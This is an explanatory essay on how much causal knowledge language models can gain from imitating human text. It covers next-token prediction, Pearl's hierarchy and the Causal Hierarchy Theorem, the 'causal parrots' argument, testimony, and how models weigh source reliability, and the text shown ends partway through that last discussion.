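# What AI models can and cannot learn about cause and effect from human text

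## What does it mean to learn about the world by imitating text?

A large language model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Developers train these models on trillions of words of news reports, textbooks, forum threads, novels and computer code, and most of what the models can tell a user about the world comes from this text. That includes cause and effect, such as why a dropped glass breaks, what a drug does to a fever, or how a landlord will react to a late payment.

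People learn about cause and effect by reading and listening, and also by acting and seeing what happens, as when they drop a glass and it breaks. In its main phase of training, a model learns only from *second-hand accounts*, which are descriptions of events that someone wrote, and never from the outcomes of its own actions. Training a model to predict the next piece of human-written text is called *text-imitation training*. Its main form, one very long run over a very large corpus, is called *pretraining*. Researchers disagree about how much causal knowledge a model can gain this way, partly because they disagree about what the procedure requires of a model.

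### Predicting the next word

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the phrase "So long and thanks for all" as an example. Given the first five words, the model in the example assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The training program then computes a *loss*, which measures how badly the prediction fitted the text, by taking the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word. Here that word is "all", so the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it had been "that", the loss would have been −ln 0.08, or about 2.53. A probability of 1 on the correct word gives a loss of zero.

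An algorithm called gradient descent then calculates whether to raise or lower each of the model's *weights* (its adjustable numbers, often billions of them) to reduce the loss, and changes each one slightly in that direction. The next time the phrase comes up, the model might give "all" a probability of 0.46. Pretraining repeats this across the whole corpus. In practice, the model predicts *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and the program averages the loss over many of them before each update.

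The loss measures only how well the model's probabilities match the words on the page, not whether those words are true. The same procedure can therefore teach a model arithmetic, facts and stereotypes. The textbook gives an example of each: "The square root of 4 is 2", the name of the author of *A Room of One's Own* (Virginia Woolf), and "The professor said that he".

The model's prediction also has no effect on the text it receives next. If it had put its highest probability on "the", the program would still have supplied the actual words, "So long and thanks for all", and moved on to the next position. Engineers call this *teacher forcing*.

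### From the event to the weights

Information about an event reaches a model's weights in five steps, through a person and the text they write. The example of a cyclist taking a right-hand bend shows what can happen at each step.

1. Something happens. To turn right at speed, the cyclist presses the handlebars briefly to the left. The front wheel swings left, the bicycle tips over to the right, and only then does it come round.
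2. The cyclist notices some of it. She feels the lean and sees the road. The push to the left lasts a moment, and her hands do it without her attention.
3. She forms a belief about the cause. As far as she can tell, she went right because she steered right.
4. She writes. In a post for beginners she advises leaning in and turning the bars to the right. She leaves out her speed, the slope of the road and whatever she supposes a beginner knows already.
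5. The model learns from what she wrote. Training raises the probability of her words in contexts like hers, and the weights get nothing of the ride except through those words.

Information can be lost or distorted at any of these steps. Attention mostly loses information, while belief distorts it, as when the record omits the push to the left and instead gives a cause that points the wrong way.

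Information theory limits how much lost information a model can recover. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) applies a theorem called the data-processing inequality. If a model's output Y depends on a record D only through a description T of that record, then I(D;Y) ≤ I(D;T), where I, the mutual information, measures how much one thing reveals about another. Later processing cannot recover what the description left out. How much this rules out depends on what counts as the description. If a model trains on the posts of thousands of cyclists, one of whom may be an engineer who fitted a sensor to the handlebars, then T is all those posts together, which hold far more information than any single one. The inequality rules out recovering only what nobody wrote down and nothing they wrote implies. It also covers only lost information, not mistakes that most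 writers share, which reach the model intact.

A user can give a model the sensor readings themselves instead of a post about them. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* acknowledges that this works for small jobs. But large records do not fit into a prompt, and the model still processes the numbers using patterns it learned from prose.

*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) makes a related argument using single sentences. "He dropped the glass, and it shattered" describes an intact glass in a hand, a release, and a broken glass on the floor. It fits a wine glass on tiles and a tumbler on concrete equally well. Because many states of the world lead to the same sentence, a learner cannot simply infer the state from the sentence, and more sentences of the same kind may not help. According to the paper, text tends to lack exact quantities, simultaneous events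 and private sensations, but it reliably conveys sequence, intention and causal relations. The cyclist's post is a reason to qualify the claim about causes, since the causal relations that text conveys are the ones its writers believed in.

Experiments can test how much models learn about the world from text, and early results surprised researchers. In *Language models and the ineffable*, Trott recalls expecting that reasoning about physical events would require physical experience. A reader of "When the rock smashed into the vase, it broke" has to work out which object broke, presumably from experience with such objects. Yet some models trained only to predict words responded much as people do, though such models remain less sensitive than humans on tasks of this kind. Trott also points out that any test of a text-only model has to be in words, so researchers can test only for what words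 can express. These tests are therefore poorly suited to finding anything that text cannot teach.

### Reading about a bicycle and riding one

A learner *observes* when it receives a record of what happened without having chosen any part of it. It *acts* when it chooses an action, takes it, sees what follows, and uses the result to make its next choice.

Someone who reads ten books on cycling learns by observing, while someone who gets on a bicycle learns by acting. The rider turns the bars a little, the bicycle tips, she turns them back, and within a second she has seen the effect of her own action. After enough of these small experiments she can ride, though she may still give the wrong account of how she turns. The reader will probably fall off at the first corner, but if one of the books was good, he can explain the push to the left, and he has learned without getting hurt that braking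 hard on the front wheel can throw a rider over the bars.

Richard Sutton is a founder of *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which a model acts, a program scores the result, and an algorithm changes the model so that it scores higher. In a 2025 interview, Patel's *Richard Sutton*, he argued that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. Patel objected that a model does predict what comes next when it predicts the next token and then updates on the surprise. Sutton replied that the next token is what the model should say, not what the world will give it in response. When Patel called next-token prediction the model's goal, Sutton answered that a goal has to be about changing the world: "Tokens come at you, and if you predict them, you don't influence them."

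Patel is right that pretraining includes a prediction, an error and a correction. But Sutton's strongest point is that it includes no choice, because the model's predictions don't change the text it is trained on. A rider who steers differently changes what happens next, and so can discover things that no earlier rider tried or reported.

Text contains other people's choices and their outcomes, as in "I grabbed the front brake and went over the bars." Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, formalizes this by writing a history as a sequence of observations and actions, o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁ and so on. A model that predicts each item from the ones before it, h, learns two distributions: π(a | h), which action tends to come next, and p(o | h, a), what tends to follow once someone has taken that action. A *world model*, an internal representation that lets a system predict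 what follows from a state and an action, needs the second distribution. So learning to predict text can in principle produce a world model even if nobody set out to build one.

Zhu also warns that plausible continuations are not necessarily accurate when someone does something unfamiliar, or over long interactions. One reason is that the people in the records chose their actions for their own reasons, so patterns in the records are a poor guide to what a new action would cause. The computer scientist Judea Pearl formalised this difference between observed patterns and the effects of actions in a hierarchy of causal questions.

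### Why predicting a text is not copying its writer

Yudkowsky (2023) argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that a model trained on human text need not be limited to what people know, even though the word "imitation" suggests such a limit, because predicting a piece of text can be much harder than producing it.

The post's clearest example is a list of numbers with their prime factors, with lines such as "8,633, 89, 97". Whoever made the list picked 89 and 97 and multiplied them. A model that works from left to right gets 8,633 first, so to put its probability on 89 it has to search for the factors, which is harder than multiplying them. Yudkowsky granted that no GPT would manage this for large primes. The example shows only that the difficulty of predicting text isn't limited by the writer's ability.

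More ordinary text has the same property. Scientists copy their results from an instrument, but a model given the methods section can predict the results table well only to the extent that its weights encode something about the chemistry that produced the numbers. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives the example of doctors writing up case histories, who only have to record which symptom came next, while predicting that symptom takes something like a theory of the disease. Similarly, a model predicting a tired typist's text has to anticipate mistakes that the typist makes without trying.

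This means Sutton's objection applies more to some passages than to others, because whether imitating text teaches a model about the world or about people depends on the passage. A thermometer log passes through the five-step chain almost unchanged, since nobody's beliefs about causes affect what gets written down. Predicting the next entry is therefore nearly the same as predicting the next temperature. In an editorial on why the economy slowed, what the writer says next can differ from what happened next. Achieving a low loss there requires a good model of the writer, who may be wrong about the economy.

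The post drew criticism in its own comment thread, some of it fair. One reader noticed that the argument establishes something about the training task, while the title makes a claim about what GPTs are. Another exchange concerned the fact that a loss can reward an ability, such as factoring, without the model ever acquiring it. A model that cannot factor 8,633 can still cut its loss by favouring odd numbers of about the right size, and training may go no further than that. One critic called a step of the reasoning invalid but did not dispute the more modest conclusion that the prediction task keeps rewarding improvement past the human level. That conclusion is enough to show that learning to predict human text does not, in principle, limit a model to human ability, though it leaves open what any actual model has learned.

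In at least one controlled experiment, a model learned about the process that generated its data by learning to predict that data. Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, trained a GPT-style network only to predict the next token in synthetic data from *structural causal models*, which are sets of equations that give each variable from its causes. The network could then answer questions about what would have happened if something had been different. It could do this even for causal models where its training had included the results of interventions, cases in which someone sets a variable on purpose, but no worked examples of such questions. The data came straight from the equations, with no human observer to miss or misread parts of it, so the experiment is evidence about what prediction can extract from a clean record, and human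 prose is much less accurate and complete.

Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* partly answers the criticism about the title by distinguishing how a system came about from how it works inside. It cites research at Anthropic on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The researchers found that the network represents how far along the line it is as a position on a helix in a six-dimensional space, and compares that with the length of the line by rotating the helix. Line breaks depend on a count of characters, and training on prediction had produced a mechanism for counting. This example cannot show whether training produces equally good mechanisms for things that text describes badly, because line breaks are in the text itself.

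### The stages of training

Jurafsky and Martin describe three stages in training a current model, and pretraining is only the first. The second, *supervised fine-tuning*, uses the same loss but trains the model to imitate a much more selective set of texts, which pair instructions with good responses. In the third, people compare two responses and mark the better one, and reinforcement learning or a related method makes responses like the preferred ones more likely.

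Training in 2026 mixes imitation with reinforcement learning. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a family of six open models in unusual detail. The team pretrained the largest on 15.1 trillion tokens. *Mid-training* followed on another 1.9 trillion, with the same next-token objective but more carefully chosen material, including records of AI agents carrying out tasks. The team then used reinforcement learning to train five specialist copies, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while declining to answer when appropriate. Each copy acted in an environment such as a search engine or a simulated user, and a verifier scored the outcome. The team merged the five into one model, then trained it by imitation again on demonstrations that targeted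 its remaining weaknesses. Reinforcement learning took 4.7 days and the final imitation stage took 8.6 days.

Other developers order the training stages differently. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model known for its reasoning, alternated twice between imitation and reinforcement, and the second round of imitation used the best outputs from the first round of reinforcement. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes fine-tuning data in general as mostly machine-made, and notes that pretraining includes almost no interactions between an agent and its environment.

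The question of what second-hand accounts can teach is therefore mainly about pretraining, which uses most of the computing power and, according to *K2-Horizon*, gives a model most of its knowledge. What reinforcement learning adds is a separate question. Even pretraining no longer uses only human text. Four of the six models share a corpus of 22 trillion tokens, roughly 10 trillion of which are synthetic. Synthetic text can add a link to the chain when a model that learned from the cyclist's post writes an exercise on cornering and the next model learns from that exercise.

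All this makes it risky to credit a finished model's abilities to text. Anthropic states in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its models of June 2026, that they underwent substantial further training after pretraining. A test of either one therefore measures the combined result of every stage. Measuring what the text alone contributed requires the model as it stood before the later stages, a version that companies seldom publish for their strongest systems. The *K2-Horizon* team released 380 saved copies of its models, taken at every stage of training, so that outsiders can run the same test before and after the model first took actions.

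## Why can observation alone not settle what causes what?

Before a model takes its first action, it can learn only from records, and records can mislead about causes. Countries that eat more chocolate per head tend to win more Nobel prizes, but few people would expect a government to win more prizes by handing out chocolate. Rich countries spend more on both research and sweets, so wealth could produce the whole pattern. Statisticians use the term *confounder* for a common cause like this, which makes two things go together although neither causes the other.

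Chocolate is an easy case because most readers know enough about prizes to reject the silly explanation. In a less familiar case, the records may fit two explanations equally well, and then collecting more records of the same kind doesn't help.

### Two explanations for one table

Suppose a researcher has files on a very large number of patients, recording whether each one took a certain drug and whether they recovered. The files don't come from a trial, so they are *observational data*, meaning records of what happened when nobody set a variable on purpose.

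In Model A, the drug works. Half of the patients take it, for reasons unrelated to their health, and 90% of those who take it recover, compared with 10% of those who don't.

In Model B the drug does nothing. Half of the patients have a hidden trait that makes them take the drug, and nobody else takes it. Recovery matches the trait 90% of the time.

Under Model A, the share of patients who take the drug and recover is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the share who take it and stay ill is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The half who don't take it split the other way. Under Model B the sums are the same with "has the trait" in place of "takes the drug", and those are the same people. Both models therefore produce this table:

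| | Recovers | Stays ill |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the drug | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Does not take it | 0.05 | 0.45 |

No statistic computed from the files can favour one model over the other. A million more files would only make the four numbers more precise.

Now suppose a health ministry makes everyone take the drug. If Model A is right, 90% of patients recover. If Model B is right, the ministry has changed who takes the drug but not who has the trait, so the recovery rate is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50%. Banning the drug would bring recovery down to 10% under Model A and leave it at 50% under Model B.

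Confounding can make a harmful drug look good. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes an invented case in which 74% of the patients who took a drug survived, against 32% of the rest. Yet if everyone took the drug, only 25% would survive, and if no one took it, 40% would. A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to the disease, and the drug helps them but harms everyone else. Doctors prescribe it mostly to patients with high blood pressure, a symptom that only resistant patients develop, so the treated group consists largely of people who had a good chance of surviving anyway. The doctors are choosing well, but the 74% survival rate among the patients they treat doesn't show what the drug would do for patients in general.

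### Seeing, doing and imagining

A *structural causal model* (SCM) makes the difference between Model A and Model B exact. It has four parts: the variables under study, some background variables whose values come from outside the model, a probability distribution over that background, and one equation for each variable under study, which produces its value from its direct causes and the background. Let X be 1 if a patient takes the drug and Y be 1 if the patient recovers. The equations are:

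- Model A: X ← U and Y ← X ⊕ N
- Model B: X ← T and Y ← T ⊕ N

U is a fair coin, T is the hidden trait, and N is good or bad luck, which equals 1 for a tenth of patients. The sign ⊕ flips the value before it when N is 1. The right-hand side of each arrow produces the left-hand side.

An *intervention*, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged. Under do(X = 1), recovery in Model A becomes 1 ⊕ N, which equals 1 for 90% of patients. In Model B the equation for recovery doesn't include X, so recovery doesn't change.

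The probability of recovery *given that* a patient took a drug, P(Y = 1 | X = 1), can differ from the probability of recovery if someone *makes* the patient take it, P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)). Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate this with two dice. If you learn that the dice add up to 2, you can be certain that they show the same number. But if a player reports a total of 2 whatever the dice show, the chance that they match stays at one in six.

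*Pearl's hierarchy* sorts causal questions into three levels, which Pearl associates with seeing, doing and imagining:

1. *Association*, P(y | x), is about what goes with what. How likely is it that a headache has gone, given that the person took an aspirin?
2. *Intervention*, P(y | do(x)), is about what happens if we act. If I take an aspirin, will my headache go?
3. *Counterfactuals*, P(yₓ | x′, y′), are about what would have happened otherwise. My headache went after I took an aspirin, so would it have gone without one?

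A randomised trial, which assigns treatment by chance, directly measures the effect of an intervention. Counterfactuals are harder because nobody can give a patient a drug, watch the result, and then repeat the same afternoon without the drug. According to Pearl's note *3 Layer Causal Hierarchy*, computing counterfactuals requires the structural equations, or at least some of their properties.

In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a trial finds that half of the patients survive with a treatment and half survive without it. Perhaps half of the patients survive whether or not they are treated, and the rest die either way. Or perhaps half survive only if treated and the other half only if untreated. The trial would have the same results in both cases. But if a patient was treated and died, the treatment was fatal in the second case, whereas in the first the patient would have died anyway.

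### The Causal Hierarchy Theorem

Bareinboim, Correa, Ibeling and Icard proved that these examples are typical of SCMs with finitely many variables and no causal loops. For a given SCM, a higher level *collapses* into a lower one when every other SCM that agrees with that SCM on all the lower-level answers also agrees on all the higher-level ones. The *Causal Hierarchy Theorem* is that the SCMs in which any collapse occurs form a set of measure zero, so an SCM drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability zero of being one of them. For almost all SCMs, then, the answers at one level do not determine the answers at the level above.

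They proved a stronger result for the step from observation to intervention, one with no exceptions. Every SCM has a counterpart that produces the same observational data but different results under some intervention. If the variables depend on one another, the counterpart can be built by letting one hidden background variable drive all of them, which is essentially how Model B arises from Model A. If they don't, one can add a dependence that doesn't show up in the data, so a correlation of zero doesn't rule out an effect either. In one such pair of models, treatment and recovery are statistically independent, yet treating everyone raises recovery from 50% to 75% in one model and does nothing in the other.

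The theorem does not show that causal inference is impossible in general, as Bareinboim and colleagues note in a footnote, and much of their chapter explains how to infer effects from observations with some extra knowledge. In the drug example, a researcher who knows that no hidden trait affects both drug-taking and recovery can read the answer, 0.9, directly from the table. Often a rough diagram of which variables influence which is enough. Sometimes an assumption about the form of the equations is enough. For example, Ibeling and Icard (2021) note in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* that observational data alone identify the whole model if all relationships are linear, the noise is non-Gaussian and there are no hidden common causes.

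That knowledge often can't come from the same data. Knowing which event came first isn't enough, since the drug precedes recovery in both Model A and Model B. Ibeling and Icard proved a related result about counterfactuals. No amount of statistical evidence can verify an assumption that would, in general, let a researcher infer counterfactuals from experiments, even when the researcher knows the order of events.

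Assumptions are also not enough without data, as *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* argues for language models. A model could have the correct diagram of causes and still get a drug's effect wrong if its estimates of how often people take the drug and recover are inaccurate.

The other way to tell the two models apart is to intervene, since even a million files could not do so on their own. If a doctor picks 20 patients at random and gives them all the drug, she should expect 18 recoveries under Model A and 10 under Model B.

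### How much observation leaves out

The theorem establishes that something is missing from observational data, but not how much. *The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) measures the missing amount in bits, using the length of the shortest computer program that prints a system's answers to a whole class of questions, such as every question about setting one variable. The *gap* is the number of extra bits such a program needs to print the interventional answers when it already has all the observational ones.

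Emadi's main result is about a family of systems with n on–off variables. One such system, with n = 21, is like a building with a main switch, ten relays and ten lamps. Each relay follows the main switch, which is on half of the time. Each lamp is on only if the main switch and every relay wired to it are on. An observer who watches for a year sees everything on or everything off, so one short sentence can describe the record completely.

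There are 100 possible wires between relays and lamps, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to wire the building, and every one of them produces that same record. The wirings give different results when someone forces a relay off. Lamps wired to that relay go dark, and the others keep following the main switch. Predicting the results of all such interventions requires knowing whether each of the 100 wires is there, which takes 100 bits. For most buildings this information cannot be compressed, because there are too few short programs to describe all the possible wirings. In general the missing information grows with the square of the number of variables, so doubling the number of relays and lamps would roughly quadruple it.

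The problem remains even if every probability the program gives may be off by a fixed margin, as long as that margin is below a quarter. A learner that only watches a randomly wired building has at most a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of working out all the answers, however long it watches. Ten experiments, each forcing one relay off, are enough to determine all the answers, and no strategy can guarantee this with fewer.

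Emadi chose these systems because their causes are so well hidden, so the result has limited implications for ordinary systems. With 21 variables, roughly two million combinations of on and off are possible, but only two ever occur. Real systems are noisier, and noise is informative. If a relay sometimes failed by itself, the observer would see which lamps went out with it. Emadi proved that the gap shrinks to a constant when every combination occurs at least occasionally, the noise in each variable is independent and the wiring diagram is known. Without the diagram, the gap can reach about log₂(n!) bits, or roughly 65 for 21 variables, even if every statistical independence in the data reflects the wiring. Hidden common causes can keep the gap growing in proportion to n even when the diagram is known.

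### The argument against scaling

Some people conclude that a passive learner could never gain causal knowledge, however much data it has or however large its network. In the Quanta Magazine interview *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018), Pearl described deep learning as a complicated form of curve fitting, stuck at the level of association, and called it a mathematical fact that associations are not enough. In *Can Foundation Models Talk Causality?* (2022), Willig, Zečević and colleagues observed that the theorem seems to refute the hope that scale alone is enough, then asked whether it really does.

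The argument is sound for a learner that meets the theorem's conditions, and neither a bigger network nor more data changes that. *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) cites earlier work showing that even arbitrarily expressive neural networks cannot, in general, recover the effects of interventions from observational data alone. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) proved in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* that when two models fit everything a learner could ever observe, the learner's worst-case error on interventions is at least half the amount by which the two models disagree. In the drug example, a researcher who has to name one recovery rate for universal treatment can do no better than 0.7, which is wrong by 0.2 whichever model is true.

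They also showed the problem in trained networks. Their images contained three handwritten digits, and the colour of the ink tracked how large each digit was. Image-recognition networks trained on 60,000 examples made no mistakes on new images of the same kind. But when the researchers edited one digit in an image, the networks' answers differed from the answer given by the digits' shapes 26% of the time, the same rate as a rule based on colour. Perfect scores on unedited images had not revealed this. The researchers could then work out what a network was responding to with about 13.6 edits per image, provided that the true account was among their initial candidates. If none of the candidates described how a network worked, the method could certify a wrong account without warning.

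The argument against scaling therefore depends on the training data being purely observational, meaning that every item records what happened when nobody set a variable on purpose, and no item states what causes what. The patient files and the digit images meet that condition. Pearl no longer thinks that text does. He told Mackenzie (2023), in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, that he had been forced to reconsider his proof because text can contain information about interventions and counterfactuals. A single sentence in a medical journal would be enough to rule out Model A if it reported that doctors gave the drug to patients chosen by coin toss and that half of them recovered.

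## Does text escape this limit by reporting other people's experiments?

An encyclopedia article on why air gets colder with height gives the conclusion physicists reached from measurements and experiments. A model can pick up that conclusion by learning which words follow which, without processing any thermometer readings.

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, called this a loophole in the Causal Hierarchy Theorem. In text, people have already written down some of the causal assumptions that a learner would otherwise have to add.

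### Statements about causes as data

The variables of a structural causal model (SCM) can be anything, including statements about another SCM. Zečević and colleagues used this to define a *meta-SCM*. A model M₂ is meta with respect to a model M₁ if observational data from M₂ are enough to answer questions about interventions in M₁. If M₁ is the atmosphere, M₂ could be the process that produces encyclopedia articles about the atmosphere.

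The paper's worked example returns to chocolate and Nobel prizes. In the published data, the correlation between a country's chocolate consumption and its laureates per head is 0.791. The example uses a simple M₁ with three fair coin tosses for each country. The country is rich if the first coin comes up heads. A rich country eats a lot of chocolate if the second coin comes up heads, and has many laureates if the third does. Poor countries have neither. An observer would find many laureates in half of the countries that eat a lot of chocolate and in only a sixth of the others. But if someone forced every country to eat a lot of chocolate, the share with many laureates would stay at its overall value, one quarter.

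M₂ has a single variable, W, whose value is the diagram of M₁. That diagram has arrows from wealth to chocolate and to prizes, but none between chocolate and prizes. In a real corpus, W would be a sentence. In the earlier version of the argument, Willig and colleagues imagined a sentence saying that GDP explains both the research facilities that lead to prizes and the chocolate production that leads to consumption. Anyone who reads W learns that forcing up chocolate consumption would not change the number of laureates, so the answer is one quarter.

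The example proves that observational data can answer questions about interventions, but it is easier than real text in two ways. The diagram doesn't contain the figure of one quarter, so a reader has to get it by counting countries or from someone who counted them. And W always has the same value, the correct diagram, whereas in a real corpus some writers would claim that chocolate feeds the brain.

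### The causal-parrot argument

Zečević and colleagues then conjectured that this is how language models get causal questions right, and called the conjecture *correlation of causal facts*. Let Q be a causal question about M₁, A the answer found in the observational data of M₂, and f the language model. The conjecture is that f(Q) = A exactly when giving that answer minimises the training error. In words, they made a stronger claim, that a model answers a causal question correctly only because the fact appeared in its training data and repeating it there was the best way to reduce that error.

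A proof would have to identify the meta-SCM that produced the causal facts in the training data, show that these facts are the lowest-loss answers to the questions, and show that models give them. The team judged the first two tasks infeasible or nearly so, and tested only the third.

The strongest version of the argument that language models are "causal parrots" runs as follows. The sentence "it gets colder as you climb" and the correct answer to "does altitude affect temperature?" occur together in text because both result from how the atmosphere works. A model learns to pair them. If writers had been wrong about altitude, the same training would have produced the wrong answer just as fluently. The model has no measurements with which to check the claim or to discover a cause that nobody has described. Correct answers are therefore evidence that the training text is accurate, but only weak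 evidence that the model can work out causes. Zečević and colleagues described this as knowing without understanding, and argued that mere knowing lacks both generalisation and justification.

The researchers tested three older models, GPT-3, Aleph Alpha's Luminous and Meta's OPT, which were trained almost entirely to imitate text. One set of 20 questions asked about chains such as "If A causes B and B causes C does A cause C?" GPT-3 got 9 right, Luminous 10 and OPT 4. Answering "yes" every time would have scored 15. The researchers also asked about pairs of variables whose causal relationship is known, using five different wordings. GPT-3 identified altitude as a cause of temperature with only one of the five, although encyclopedias state this fact. The researchers concluded that these models were weak parrots, which failed to repeat much of what their training text contained.

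The team also tested what happens when the relevant fact is certainly available. They turned 16,567 cause-and-effect pairs from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday knowledge, into sentences, then answered each causal question by finding the sentence that an OpenAI text-comparison model rated most similar to it. This worked in all five wordings for smoking and cancer, a pair that ConceptNet contains word for word, but was unreliable where the team could find no matching entry. The result fits the parrot thesis, but it can't show that a language model answers questions the same way, because the researchers built the lookup themselves.

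The team later added GPT-4, which had also been trained by reinforcement learning from human ratings. It got all 20 chain questions right. The researchers suspected that their questions had ended up in its training data, since an earlier version of the paper was already online. But they didn't raise this concern about another set of questions, some about invented things named Quab, Blaong and Wahrg. GPT-4 answered all six invented-word questions correctly, while GPT-3 and OPT got none right.

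No writer had ever reported what a Quab causes, so GPT-4 must have applied a general rule to a new case. A defender of the parrot thesis can reply, probably correctly, that the rule itself is in the text, since logic textbooks explain it. But a student who learns a rule from a book and applies it to new cases has generalised, so this reply weakens the thesis considerably. What remains of the thesis is that the model's knowledge of particular causes in the world comes from other people. Newer tests of causal reasoning have examined how much models can do with that knowledge.

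### Does it matter where a fact came from?

Most people who know that smoking causes lung cancer learned it from a teacher, a doctor or a cigarette packet, and have never examined the evidence. Philosophers call this kind of source *testimony*. Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, reports that most philosophers consider it an important source of knowledge, and perhaps the only way to acquire anything like the breadth of knowledge we usually think we have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes Coady's argument that most of us lack the time and resources to confirm what we hear about history, medicine or biology. If causal beliefs learned second-hand could not count as knowledge, hardly anyone would know much about causes.

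Zečević and colleagues define a machine-learning model as causal with respect to a question if it can give the right interventional answer, and they note that it makes no difference where the answer came from. So their objection has to be about justification, and philosophers disagree about what justifies a belief based on testimony.

*Reductionists* hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that these reasons can't ultimately rest on more testimony. Otherwise the justification could be circular, with Alice's word depending on Bill's, Bill's on Carly's, and Carly's on Alice's. A person can check a few claims directly, for example by visiting a friend who says she has a new puppy. A model in pretraining can only compare what Alice wrote with what Bill and Carly wrote, so by this standard almost none of its causal knowledge is justified.

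*Non-reductionists* hold that hearers may believe what they are told unless they have a reason to doubt it, and some add that hearers must stay alert to such reasons. This standard is easier to meet, but it still requires hearers to respond to signs of unreliability. In the encyclopedia's example, Quinn is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he would believe anything Kevin said. When Kevin truthfully says that he is moving to Brooklyn, Quinn believes him, but some philosophers deny that Quinn knows this, because he would have believed a lie just as readily.

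Another case from the encyclopedia concerns Stella, a creationist who has read the textbooks and teaches her pupils that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, although she doesn't believe it. Some philosophers argue that her pupils come to know it from her. If these philosophers are right, a source can pass on knowledge that it doesn't have. A user could then learn a causal fact from a language model even if the model understands nothing, as long as the route from the original evidence to the user is reliable.

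The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues take a similar view of language models. *Imitation versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) argued that the models are *cultural technologies*, which help people pass on knowledge, and that asking whether they are intelligent agents is the wrong place to start. Shalizi (2025) defines a cultural technology as one that changes how knowledge is passed on, as writing and printing did. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, describes a large model as an imperfect, compressed summary of what people have written, which users can query and rearrange. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) adds that such a model puts its users in a relationship with the people who wrote its training text, although the users seem to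 be dealing only with a machine.

On this account, people find things out by acting on the world and revising their ideas, and a cultural technology then spreads the results, whether they are right or wrong. Farrell and colleagues conclude that large models have "no conception of truth and falsity". This is a fair description of the pretraining objective, but a trained model may still be able to tell well-founded claims from badly founded ones. Editors, peer review and libel law have visible effects on published text. A trial report in a medical journal looks very different from a post on a health forum, and a model that predicts both well has to learn the difference.

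### A hundred pages about a remedy

Suppose a corpus contains 100 pages about a herbal remedy, of which 80 are anecdotes and 20 are reports of randomised trials. The remedy works according to 90% of the anecdotes and 10% of the trial reports.

| | Pages | Writer says it works | Writer says it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anecdotes | 80 | 72 | 8 |
| Trial reports | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| All pages | 100 | 74 | 26 |

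A model that has learned these pages perfectly gives "works" a probability of 0.74 when it has no information about which kind of page it is completing. If the context contains signs of a trial report, such as a control group and a sample size, the probability drops to 0.10, which is also a correct prediction of the text.

Training produces this behaviour because it lowers the loss. A model that gives 0.74 on every page has an average loss of 0.57. A model that gives 0.90 in anecdotes and 0.10 in trial reports has an average loss of 0.33, so training pushes a model to notice what kind of page it is reading. A model that follows the trials and gives 0.10 everywhere has an average loss of 1.73, because it is wrong about what most of the anecdotes contain. Pretraining therefore pushes a model to give each kind of writer's answer in that writer's setting, rather than the best-supported answer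 everywhere.

Even 0.10 is only the share of trial reports with a favourable result, not the probability that the remedy works. Suppose a trial of a working remedy finds an effect 80% of the time, and a trial of a useless one finds an effect 10% of the time by luck or error. If the 20 trials are honest and independent, two favourable results and 18 unfavourable ones are about nine billion times more likely if the remedy is useless than if it works. A sensible reader would conclude that the remedy almost certainly doesn't work. That conclusion may not appear on any page, and reaching it requires a further inference about how trials behave.

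The model therefore learns what people say, who says it, and in what setting. It has to infer the truth about the remedy from that.

### What recovering the truth requires

The model needs signs that reliably distinguish good sources from bad ones. Suppose 20 of the 80 anecdotes are advertisements written to look like trial reports, and 18 of those are favourable. The corpus then has 40 pages that look like trials, 20 of them favourable, and the probability of "works" in a trial-like context rises from 0.10 to 0.50.

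When the signs are reliable, models can learn to use them. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) replaced the names of famous people with random aliases. They then fine-tuned Pythia, an open model that had only been pretrained on text, on questions and answers about these people, mixed with separate "definitions" stating whom each alias stood for. Each definition began with one of two random strings. One string always marked definitions that agreed with the questions and answers, and the other always marked definitions that contradicted them. In a second round, the researchers trained the model on new definitions without any questions and answers to check them against. The model absorbed the definitions with the reliable string more than those with the unreliable one.

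The effect was small, though larger in bigger models. The model also learned some of the contradictory definitions. When the researchers asked directly whom an alias stood for, definitions that began with a new string did better than those that began with the proven one, and the team couldn't explain why.

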